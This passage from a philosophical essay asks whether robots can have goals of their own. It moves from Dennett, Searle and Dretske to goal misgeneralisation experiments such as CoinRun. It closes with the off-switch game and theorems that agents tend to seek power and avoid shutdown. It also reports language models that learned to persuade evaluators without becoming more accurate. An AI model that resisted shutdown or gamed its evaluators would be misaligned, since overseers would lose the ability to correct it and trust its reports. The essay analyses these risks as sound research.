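A critic can accept all this and still say that the robot's goals are not its own. Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean being about something, as a belief is about the weather or a goal is about a parcel. John Searle argued that human minds have intentionality in their own right, while maps, books and computers have it only because people use them in certain ways. Philosophers call the first kind original intentionality and the second derived intentionality.

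Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, denies that anyone has original intentionality. He begins with a vending machine built to accept American quarters. It also accepts some Panamanian coins, which have the same size, weight and metal. In the United States, accepting one of these coins counts as a mistake. If a drinks company in Panama then chooses the machine to detect Panamanian coins, accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Most philosophers would accept this about vending machines. Bennett thinks the machine is a poor model for minds because it does nothing to get coins, and so lacks even the rudimentary goal that a thermostat has.

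In Dennett's main example, a person wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to survive that long is to hibernate in a capsule that will open in 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for four centuries, and distant descendants may not care about it. A fixed installation near water and sunlight might work, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a freeway there. So the person builds a giant robot and hibernates inside it.

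The sleeper can't give instructions, so the robot has to find energy, anticipate danger and adapt its plans. If other people have had the same idea, it will meet rival robots that need the same fuel and lubricants, and it must work out when to compete and when to form an alliance. To do all this, it will almost certainly need to monitor its own internal states, and it could report what it takes them to mean. Its final goal is to preserve the sleeper, but it derives other goals from that one. Some of them may lead to projects that last a century, and some of those projects may be unwise. Another robot might persuade it to abandon the mission for some other cause, and it could then act against everything its owner wanted, or destroy itself.

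Anyone who thinks that artifacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot has no goals except borrowed ones. Dennett then turns to Richard Dawkins's description of living bodies as "survival machines" for their genes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The robot's goals are merely derived, because a design process shaped it to preserve something else, the sleeper.
2. Natural selection shaped human beings in a similar way to preserve their genes.
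3. Therefore human goals are merely derived too.

Dennett accepts that no goals are original and doesn't find this depressing. Human goals are still real, and people can ignore the interests of their genes, for instance by deciding not to have children. An outside source therefore doesn't disqualify a robot's goals, just as it doesn't disqualify human thirst.

Genes don't plan anything, and nobody sat down to design human beings. Dennett admits both points. He traces human purposes back to natural selection itself, which has no foresight and represents nothing, and he thinks this is the right place for the chain to end, because it ends without another mind whose purposes would need explaining. The cost is that there is no designer to consult. Where two readings of what a creature wants fit the evidence equally well, Dennett holds that there is no further fact about which is correct. In *Postscript,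 1994* (Dennett, 1994) he recalled being astonished that philosophers dismissed the argument, since the biology behind it was not controversial. (Dretske did engage with it, and answered that the robot could acquire goals of its own by learning.)

Dennett's argument is about where goals come from, but an intrinsic goal also requires a stake in the outcome. In his story, a move is bad if it makes the robot worse at protecting the sleeper. If the robot falls into a ravine, the sleeper may die, but nothing in the story suggests that the fall is bad for the robot. By contrast, a hiker who falls is badly off whatever happens to her genes. Dennett may therefore have removed one objection to robots having goals of their own without showing that this robot has any.

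### Are human goals borrowed?

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room following a rule book for matching Chinese symbols. His written answers are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand what he writes. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He also considered the "robot reply", according to which the program would understand if engineers put it in a robot whose cameras and limbs connected the symbols to things in the world.

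Searle answered that this reply already concedes his point, because it adds something to the program. He also thought the addition wouldn't help, because the man, if placed inside the robot, wouldn't know that some of his symbols come from a camera and others drive the motors. In a delivery robot, he might hand out the symbols that close the gripper on a parcel without suspecting that there is a parcel, so although he wants to follow the rules, no one inside the robot wants the parcel.

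But the man is only one part of the robot. A customer wants the parcel even though no single neuron in the customer's brain does. Searle believed that brains produce intentionality through particular causal powers, and that a machine with equivalent powers could have it too. He couldn't specify those powers, so it is hard to check whether a given robot lacks them. His example gives good reason to doubt that cameras and arms are enough to give a robot goals, but less reason to think that no robot could ever have them.

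Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues against the comparison with natural selection. He points out that an outside cause doesn't make a feature derived. His shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but that doesn't make its colour derived. In his view, computer intentionality is derived in a stronger sense, because the programmer's work is enough to explain what the program is for, just as a designer's work is enough to explain what a corkscrew is for.

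Nanay doubts that natural selection can explain this much. Some philosophers of biology, led by Elliott Sober, hold that selection only eliminates. On their view, an animal has a trait because of mutation and inheritance, and the death of an uncle who lacked the trait doesn't help explain why his nephew has it. Others disagree, so Dennett is relying on a disputed claim.

Even if selection does explain traits, it acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, which leaves open why the person's own heart is the same type of thing. Answering that they share a function is circular, because function is what selection was meant to explain. Shape can't be the criterion, because hearts vary between species and some are malformed. Common descent is too broad, because an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian have a common origin but are different kinds of limb.

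That objection would also threaten the ordinary claim that hearts are for pumping blood because selection favoured hearts that pumped. Many biologists would rather accept an untidy notion of type than give up that claim. The point about the shirt seems harder to answer, though it also helps the case for robots, since an engineer is an outside cause too. It matters how much the engineer's work explains, and it explains less when the states that guide the robot come from training rather than from a programmer. Nanay says his argument doesn't show that computers can't think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

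Bennett thinks the appeal to genes was unnecessary, since people credited each other with wants for thousands of years before anyone had heard of natural selection. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes at bits of bark. To decide whether it wants flies or just small dark objects, Dennett would ask what selection favoured, while Bennett would watch what else the animal does. If it catches flies in other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, it wants flies, and the bark was a mistake. The same test could show whether the delivery robot is after parcels or brown boxes in general, without anyone having to ask its makers. This approach keeps much of Dennett's position on robots but drops his most controversial claim about people.

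### Guidance from a larger structure

The biologist Daniel McShea also rejects the idea that goals have to originate inside an agent, but he looks for their source in its surroundings instead of its history. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, start from two abilities that goal-directed things share. *Persistence* is the ability to get back on course after a disturbance, and *plasticity* is the ability to head for the goal from many starting points. A thrown ball has neither, since it doesn't correct its path after a gust of wind.

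McShea and Babcock explain both abilities by a *field*, a large structure that surrounds the smaller thing it guides. A ship's sound fills the water around a torpedo, so the torpedo can pick up the right course wherever it strays. A dung beetle has to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile before other beetles steal it, and it uses the Milky Way to keep its direction. McShea and Babcock accept that internal mechanisms are necessary too. But a sunflower's mechanisms contain no information about where the sun is, so they can't explain by themselves how the flower follows it.

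McShea extends the idea to people in *Teleology*, a summary of his work. Someone who sets out for the post office can stop for a newspaper, take a phone call and drive around a closed road, and still arrive. McShea suggests that the want to get there is a field inside the brain, larger than the thoughts it directs. On this view, the field is outside the thoughts but still inside the person.

This makes the theory harder to apply to robots. It fits a robot guided by a signal from its dock, but a delivery robot receives no such signal from a parcel. The delivery robot stays on its errand because its planner stores the request, which remains in force while the robot drives round a chair. If a stored request counts as a field, then almost any lasting instruction might count as one too, and the theory explains less than it seemed to in the torpedo example.

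McShea also differs from Dennett in treating goal-directedness as a physical arrangement, which a thing has or lacks whether or not ascribing goals to it helps an observer. His *Machine wanting* (2013) argues that wants are physical things, not propositions, so no machine that only performs logic will ever want anything. He imagines a purely logical being that sees a bear charging, correctly infers that the bear will eat it, and doesn't care. To build a machine that cares, engineers would first have to understand the physical structure of goal-directed systems. Nesting alone would probably not be enough, because a homing torpedo already has it.

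### A number for goal-directedness

If having a goal is a matter of predictable behaviour, it should be measurable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

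Their example of a mouse looking for cheese works equally well with a delivery robot in the middle of a corridor. A parcel lies at the left end or the right end with equal probability, and the robot can see which. Let the utility U be +1 if the robot goes toward the parcel and −1 if it goes away. The model of a robot with this goal is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′, s))

Here s is the parcel's position, d is the direction the robot takes, and the sum runs over both directions d′. The number β represents how reliably the robot pursues the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and at a high β it nearly always goes the right way. For each level of success, this is the most random behaviour that achieves it, so the model assumes nothing else about the robot. The measure uses whichever β fits best:

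MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d | s) − ln ½]

The E is the average over what the robot does. If the robot goes toward the parcel on 80 percent of trips, the best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, because the model then also predicts 80 percent. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19.

| Trips toward the parcel | MEG |
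|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A robot that always goes away from the parcel is as predictable as one that always goes toward it, which explains the odd-looking last row. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give the robot that goes away a negative score.

When nobody knows what the goal might be, the method searches a whole class of possible utility functions and takes the highest score. This could be useful in a home. If the robot that still waits outside the empty study scored high for being there, that would reveal a goal nobody set. But someone has to choose which outcomes the utility functions cover. A robot whose choices are fixed by its situation gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of making exactly those choices, so that score is uninformative. The method also requires running different policies in the robot's environment,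 and MacDermott and colleagues tested it only in small grid worlds.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where every path is equally good and so all behaviour is equally directed at cheese. This example does little to undermine MEG, since MEG is zero in that case and the mouse's path provides no evidence. Their stronger point is that the same behaviour can fit several goals that differ in detail. A mouse that heads for the cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. The delivery robot's trips might likewise fit the goal of bringing the parcel, pleasing the customer or finishing the task. Further tests can separate some of these goals, as Bennett would recommend, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested.

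Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and another network could not identify from the weights which task each had learned. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success with a much larger model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square. They recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves from its internal activity, and its actions were broadly consistent with both.

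The behavioural tests by Arghal and colleagues show why looking inside the model may be necessary. When they put a key in the grid but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. That could mean the model had something like an interest in keys, or that it mistakenly expected to need one. They give two further reasons not to rely on behaviour alone. A system may have a goal but fail because it lacks the ability to achieve it, and a system with bad goals may behave well while doing so serves those goals.

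MEG can also fail to distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a later outcome only through an intermediate state, its score for the intermediate state is at least as high as its score for the outcome. If the robot's morning choices affect the afternoon's deliveries only through its battery charge at noon, its score for charge will be at least as high as its score for deliveries, even when it charges only to make the deliveries.

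The score depends on what the robot does in its environment, not how it came to do it. Two robots that behave identically in the same house get the same score, even if an engineer wrote one robot's rules and the other robot learned its own. Dennett would accept this, because he thinks origins make no deep difference. The score also doesn't depend on what is good for the robot. The utility function is the observer's guess about which outcomes the robot brings about, and the guess can be good even if those outcomes don't benefit the robot. A homing torpedo that never missed could get the highest possible score for hitting the ship, though hitting the ship destroys the torpedo.

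## The view that learning gives a system its own goals

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a system such as a robot can act for reasons of its own if it has learned its rules, but acts for an engineer's reasons if the engineer wrote them. His theory does not require the system to have a body that can starve or break.

### Why the rat presses the lever

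Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain Dretske's theory with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. Dretske calls this the *triggering* cause. The *structuring* cause is the reason the thermostat was connected to the door. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in hot weather. In this example, the structuring cause depends on what a person believed and wanted.

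Dretske looked for cases in which no person does the structuring. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Even before training, some state of the rat's brain occurs when the light is on and so *indicates* the light, as a wide tree ring indicates a year of good growth. At first this state has no effect on the rat's paw, but after enough rewarded presses it makes the rat press the lever. It gained this control only because it was correlated with the light, since pressing in the dark earned nothing. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain why it now moves the paw. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state, which now has the function of indicating the light. He counts it as a simple belief, which can be false if something else triggers it in the dark.

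The delivery robot could learn where its charger is in the same way. Suppose it arrives in a new home with no map. The charger has a green lamp, and a pattern of activity in the robot's network, C, occurs whenever the lamp is in view. At first, C has no particular effect on the wheels. The robot wanders, and a learning rule strengthens whatever it was doing just before its battery began to fill. After a few weeks, C makes the robot drive to the lamp whenever its charge is low.

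The low battery and the green light trigger each trip. The structuring cause is that C indicated the charger, so driving forward when C occurred brought power. No engineer decided that C should steer the robot, and perhaps no engineer knows that C exists. If the makers had instead programmed the robot to approach green lamps, a similar state would control the wheels, but only because the makers knew what it indicated. If the household buys a router with a green light, the learning robot may drive up to it and try to dock. On Dretske's theory, this is a mistake by a standard that came from the robot's own learning.

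The example makes a stronger case that the robot has a belief of its own than that it has its own goal. Dretske treated a basic desire as an internal condition that makes some outcome rewarding, as thirst makes water rewarding. Learning uses such a condition but doesn't create it, and in the robot an engineer wrote the rule that makes charging the battery rewarding. Learning adds goals that serve the basic one, such as reaching the green lamp. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's theory fits conditioning in animals well but omits necessary features of human thought, so a robot that satisfied it might have reasons only in the sense that a conditioned rat does.

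### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, builds on Dretske's theory but thinks its conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned by assigning probabilities to 1,000 categories for each picture, then adjusting its network after receiving the correct label. Some pattern in the network came to indicate pandas, and training gave that pattern control over the answer "panda" because it indicated pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it isn't pursuing anything. Its function is to label pictures, just as a heart's function is to pump blood, and having that function doesn't make a heart an agent.

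AlexNet's answers have no effect on which picture comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of something later. Butlin makes this the test. On his "instrumental view", something is an agent if and only if:

1. A process that involves learning has led it to respond to different inputs with different outputs.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, which works to promote a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

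Reinforcement learning meets both conditions. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for driving from the corridor onto its charger and nothing for driving from the kitchen into the corridor. Let γ be 0.9, let all estimates start at zero, and let the robot correct each error in full. The first time it docks, its estimate for that last move rises to 10. The next time it drives from the kitchen into the corridor, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9. Entering the corridor has never earned anything, yet the robot now prefers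 it to a weak charging mat in the kitchen that earns 1 and ends the trip.

Butlin counts DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, as an agent. Such a system becomes an agent gradually as it learns, and it remains one if engineers then stop its learning, because its past learning still explains what it does. A program that learned from recorded examples to copy DQN's moves would not be an agent. Nor is a language model trained only to predict the next word, because during that training its outputs never affect its later inputs. Butlin also accepts that a perfect copy of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Many people will find that hard to believe, since the copy would behave just as the adult would.

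This test gives strange results for the parts of a household robot. A vision-language-action model that only imitates demonstrations fails, while a controller that learned to balance by reinforcement learning passes, although it has no information about parcels. Whether the planner passes depends on its training. Developers now use reinforcement learning on leading language models too, and a planner trained this way on tasks with many steps would probably pass.

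Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), goes further, arguing that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that this shows only that they choose actions by calculating the value of the outcomes. Philosophers usually expect more of an agent that acts for reasons, and Dung proposes that it would be enough if the agent had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

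Dung prefers to describe agency along five dimensions instead of using a single test. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the delivery robot, as inferred from Dung's conditions.

| Dimension | What it takes | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in varied conditions; at a higher level, comparing the value of possible outcomes | Yes, since it finds another route when the corridor is blocked |
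| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; at a higher level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Recharges unprompted but waits for errands; higher if it learns in the home |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person's help | High |
| Planning | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value, over longer or shorter periods | Depends on how the planner learned |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Doubtful |

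Dung judges that a language model that only produces text lacks autonomy and efficacy, and that a game-playing program has little efficacy because it acts only in a virtual world. Putting a language model in charge of a robot therefore raises its efficacy considerably. But having a body does not make a system more autonomous in where its goals come from. Dung thinks cats are highly autonomous because they acquire new preferences during their lives, including ones that no designer intended to give them.

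### The agent that ran past the coin

Learning can produce a goal that conflicts with the designers' goal. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

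An agent that ignores coins will still bump into many of them. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. When the coins were moved, a baseline agent got the coin 55.50 percent of the time, and the trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. Even that advantage may have come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Researchers could easily prevent the mistake once they knew about it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a more general remedy, training for the worst case instead of the average. It proves that goal misgeneralisation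 can't occur if training minimises the largest expected regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got, although existing methods don't always achieve this.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying. The agent had apparently come to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake.

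### Unspecified goals in newer systems

These agents may only have been confused. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether trained agents have consistent preferences in situations that training never covered. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, then trained most of them again with another target. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

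They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

Training rewarded the agents for reaching one object at a time and gave them no information about how to rank two. Yet scores given to the objects based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. No set of scores could fit the choices of an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

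An agent also still valued features of its first target after 3 million further steps of training on a different one. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences considerably. A delivery robot that learned to fetch parcels and later laundry might have different preferences from one that learned laundry first. These results come from small mazes, but they are good evidence that training can produce stable preferences that nobody specified.

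The evidence from robots is weaker. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot policy that succeeded on 44.6 percent of tabletop tasks without any instruction, compared with 47.8 percent for a policy that received instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot told to pick up salad dressing closed its gripper on empty air after the researchers had removed the bottle, and it made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. Such a policy follows the person's goal only loosely, but it hardly seems to have another goal. Langosco and colleagues would call this a failure of capability, because the policy doesn't adjust competently to the new situation.

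Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found something closer to goal misgeneralisation. They trained policies on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and then swapped the positions. Many policies attempted the task that matched the camera view instead of the one in the instruction. A small model called SmolVLA never did this, but versions with other pretrained vision-language models did to varying degrees after training on the same data, so the training data alone don't determine what a policy learns to follow. Still, people had assigned both tasks, and the camera view only determined which one the robot attempted. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a related effect in the robot model π0.5, where swapping in the internal signal from another task's instruction sends the arm to that task's object.

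The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made language models better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them more accurate. The report treats this as *goal misspecification*, meaning that developers rewarded an imperfect substitute for what they wanted. The experiment shows that training can produce unintended behaviour, but it doesn't establish that convincing people was the models' goal. Similarly, the language model that picked up keys in a grid with no doors may just have expected to need them.

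### A goal without a stake

The CoinRun agent's tendency to run right is self-generated in the relevant sense. Nobody specified it, it differs from the assigned goal, and the agent pursues it skilfully. But the agent neither benefits from reaching the end of the level nor suffers if a monster stops it halfway. It therefore has no stake in getting there, so running right isn't an intrinsic goal.

Dung similarly argues that a system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to have interests based on agency, but that this isn't enough for those interests to matter to it in a morally relevant way. Dung discusses the proposal that a system's interests might start to matter when it can reflect on them and endorse them. A language-model planner's written endorsement would be weak evidence of this, like the earlier text about "docking anxiety". In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*,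 Butlin considers what a system would need besides consciousness for its experiences to feel good or bad. His initial idea is that such experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. In the charging example, the robot's estimate of 9 for entering the corridor ranks that move above the mat. The estimate is a forecast of reward, and it would be the same if the reward stood for something that didn't benefit the robot.

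A rat's learned habits differ from the robot's because food was good for the rat before it learned to press a lever. Pressing the lever matters to the rat because eating does. The robot's trips to the charger could matter to it in the same way only if being charged already mattered to it. Learning can make new goals matter to a system when something already does, but these examples give no reason to think that learning alone can make anything matter to it.

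A defender of the learning view could reply that this standard is too strict. A football fan may gain nothing from a win except a satisfied wish, yet wanting the team to win is clearly the fan's own goal. Perhaps failing to get what one wants is itself a loss, in which case any system with a learned goal has something to lose. This is a serious argument about people, who are disappointed when their team loses. It is less convincing for the CoinRun agent, because it implies that the researchers harmed the agent every time they put a wall in its way.

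For alignment, a goal without a stake may matter just as much. A robot that learned to fetch parcels in homes where they were always in the hall might drive expertly to the hall while the parcel sits on the kitchen table. The household has the same problem whether or not the robot cares about halls. (Whether such a robot would also resist being switched off is a further question.)

### Who chose the reward, and which goal did it produce?

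As with set points, one can object that designers choose the training signal, so a learned goal is still theirs. Dretske seems to have had some sympathy with this objection. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske denied that intelligence could be artificial, because he thought that genuine intelligence has to come from learning and that nothing artificial could come from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* had mentioned learning in artificial networks.

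CoinRun is a good answer to the objection as it stands. The designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but it learned to run past it, so choosing the reward did not determine the goal. Designers still have considerable influence over what an agent learns to pursue. Changing 2 percent of the levels largely corrected the agent's goal, and Brown and Young's simple model predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. If developers can foresee an unwanted goal, they can be responsible for it even though they didn't specify it.

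Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that the same behaviour fits many goals is harder to answer. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. During training, "find the line" and "find the yellow thing" had predicted the same behaviour. In CoinRun, the coin and the wall were always at the far right during training, so the researchers later let the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases, which suggests that it was not trying to reach the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so even a single agent may not have a single goal.

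This is a particular problem for a theory based on history. A state that indicated the coin during training also indicated the wall and the end of the level, so Dretske's account doesn't settle which of them the state came to represent. Butlin explains an agent's actions by their contribution to reward, and in CoinRun the reward came only from the coin. By that standard, the agent's goal might still be the coin, and running past it would be a failure rather than the pursuit of a goal of its own. A defender of the theory could use history to decide whether a system has goals and later behaviour to decide what they are. That seems sensible, but someone would then have to test the agent in new situations to find out what it learned.

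### Programs without bodies

The learning view also applies to programs that have no body. DQN, a program that plays Atari games, meets Butlin's conditions. Someone who thinks goals require a body will conclude that the conditions are too weak. Butlin could answer that a game is enough for learning from consequences, because the program's moves change what it sees next and how many points it can get.

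A body makes some difference. The delivery robot's mistakes can break a vase, and it will meet situations in the physical world that no training set covered, so misgeneralised goals have more chances to affect what it does. Both are reasons to worry more about a robot's goals, but neither is a reason to think the goals are its own. If the learning view is right, Mumuni and Mumuni were wrong to treat embodiment as the foundation of goal-directedness, because DQN was an agent in 2015 without a body, and a robot arm that has only copied demonstrations is not an agent.

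## Whether a robot without goals of its own would resist being switched off

A household mostly needs to know whether its delivery robot's off switch will work. The current robot has no stake of its own in staying on, but the goal people gave it is still a reason to stay on, because it can't deliver a parcel while it is off. If an assigned goal is enough to make a robot protect itself, controlling it is a problem whether or not it has intrinsic goals. Otherwise, much more depends on whether robots can have goals of their own.

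### Fetching the coffee

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues explain why this might be harder than it sounds. They credit the main reason to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation is likely to be an instrumental goal for a robot. Even a robot that is otherwise indifferent to its own survival has to avoid dying if that would prevent it from achieving its goal. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

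The same reasoning applies to a robot delivering a parcel. Staying on is only a means to delivering it, just as Toda's fungus eater ate only in order to mine. The argument assumes that the robot can foresee what shutdown would do to the delivery, that this affects what it does, and that it has no stronger reason to accept the shutdown. It doesn't assume that anything is good or bad for the robot. A simple robot vacuum has a task and an off switch but no information about how they are related. A language-model planner has learned from many descriptions of off switches, so it can easily work out how being switched off would affect its task.

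In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised the argument in two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal might be. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates include self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources. Together the theses suggest that people could expect a machine to protect itself even if they knew nothing about its final goal.

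### Does a will to live have to evolve?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun rejected this expectation in their 2019 Scientific American article *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argue that animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through. Intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't set them, so it can serve whatever goals people choose.

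This is a good reason not to expect survival as a *final* goal. But it doesn't answer Omohundro, who never assumed that the robot had a survival instinct. If intelligence is the ability to find the means to a goal, an intelligent delivery robot should be able to work out that staying on helps it deliver a parcel. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave much the same answer when Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) asked him whether Anthropic's model Claude has a survival instinct. He pointed to the ability of a sufficiently intelligent agent to create subgoals.

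The philosopher Maarten Boudry's version of the evolutionary argument does bear on instrumental goals. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* compares AI development to the domestication of animals, because designers decide which systems get to "reproduce" and select for friendliness and obedience. (Boudry was responding to Dan Hendrycks, who thinks competition between developers already exposes AI systems to natural selection.) A well-trained retriever gives up the bird although it could keep it, and designers might likewise select for robots that accept shutdown although they could resist. But obedience would then result from the designers' work rather than from the absence of evolution, and one would have to test how well they had done.

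### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal argument into a theorem by asking how many of a machine's possible goals are best achieved by avoiding shutdown.

Suppose the delivery robot will either settle permanently in one of nine rooms or be switched off for good, and each of these ten outcomes has a random value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is best for 10 percent of the goals drawn this way, and staying on is best for the other 90 percent. With *n* rooms, the share of goals for which staying on is best is *n*/(*n* + 1).

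Turner and colleagues don't need to assume any particular distribution. If a goal ranks shutdown highest, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of the kitchen produces another possible goal that favours staying on. Every goal that favours shutdown has such a counterpart, so at least half of the rearrangements of any goal favour staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three quarters for a toy environment with three lasting alternatives to shutdown, matching *n*/(*n* + 1) for *n* = 3. It adds that perhaps only one in a million goals would make it best for the player in the video game Pac-Man to die immediately.

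Turner and colleagues also define how much power a situation gives an agent. Roughly, it is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the greatest total reward the agent can get starting from state s, and γ discounts later rewards. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a robot that is permanently off has a power of 0.5, because it can only get the reward for being off, which averages 0.5. A robot that can go straight to any of nine rooms and stay there has a power of 0.9, the average of the highest of nine such numbers.

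Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to more power than another but is the better choice for only a third of goals. This can happen because a powerful position is one that is good on average across goals, even if most goals would be slightly better served by another position.

The theorem's reasoning also applies beyond shutdown. It implies that a robot tends not to end up in any particular spot, such as the middle of the living room, because it could end up in so many others. But a robot can pass through the middle of the living room and leave, whereas it can't leave a permanent shutdown. If a household switches its robot off at night and on again in the morning, the shutdown is temporary. A robot that could count on this would lose a few hours but could still reach every room afterwards.

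### Later choices and the price of resistance

The 90 percent figure also depends on letting the robot choose its room. If it stays on but chance decides which of the nine rooms it ends up in, staying on is worth the average of nine random values. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, this average beats the value of shutdown only half the time. The advantage of staying on therefore comes entirely from the choices the robot would have later.

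Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. Gallow proves that if Sia faces a single decision between two acts, with no further choices to come, her desires are as likely to favour one act as the other, even if one of them would keep her alive. Gallow does find three biases, towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later.

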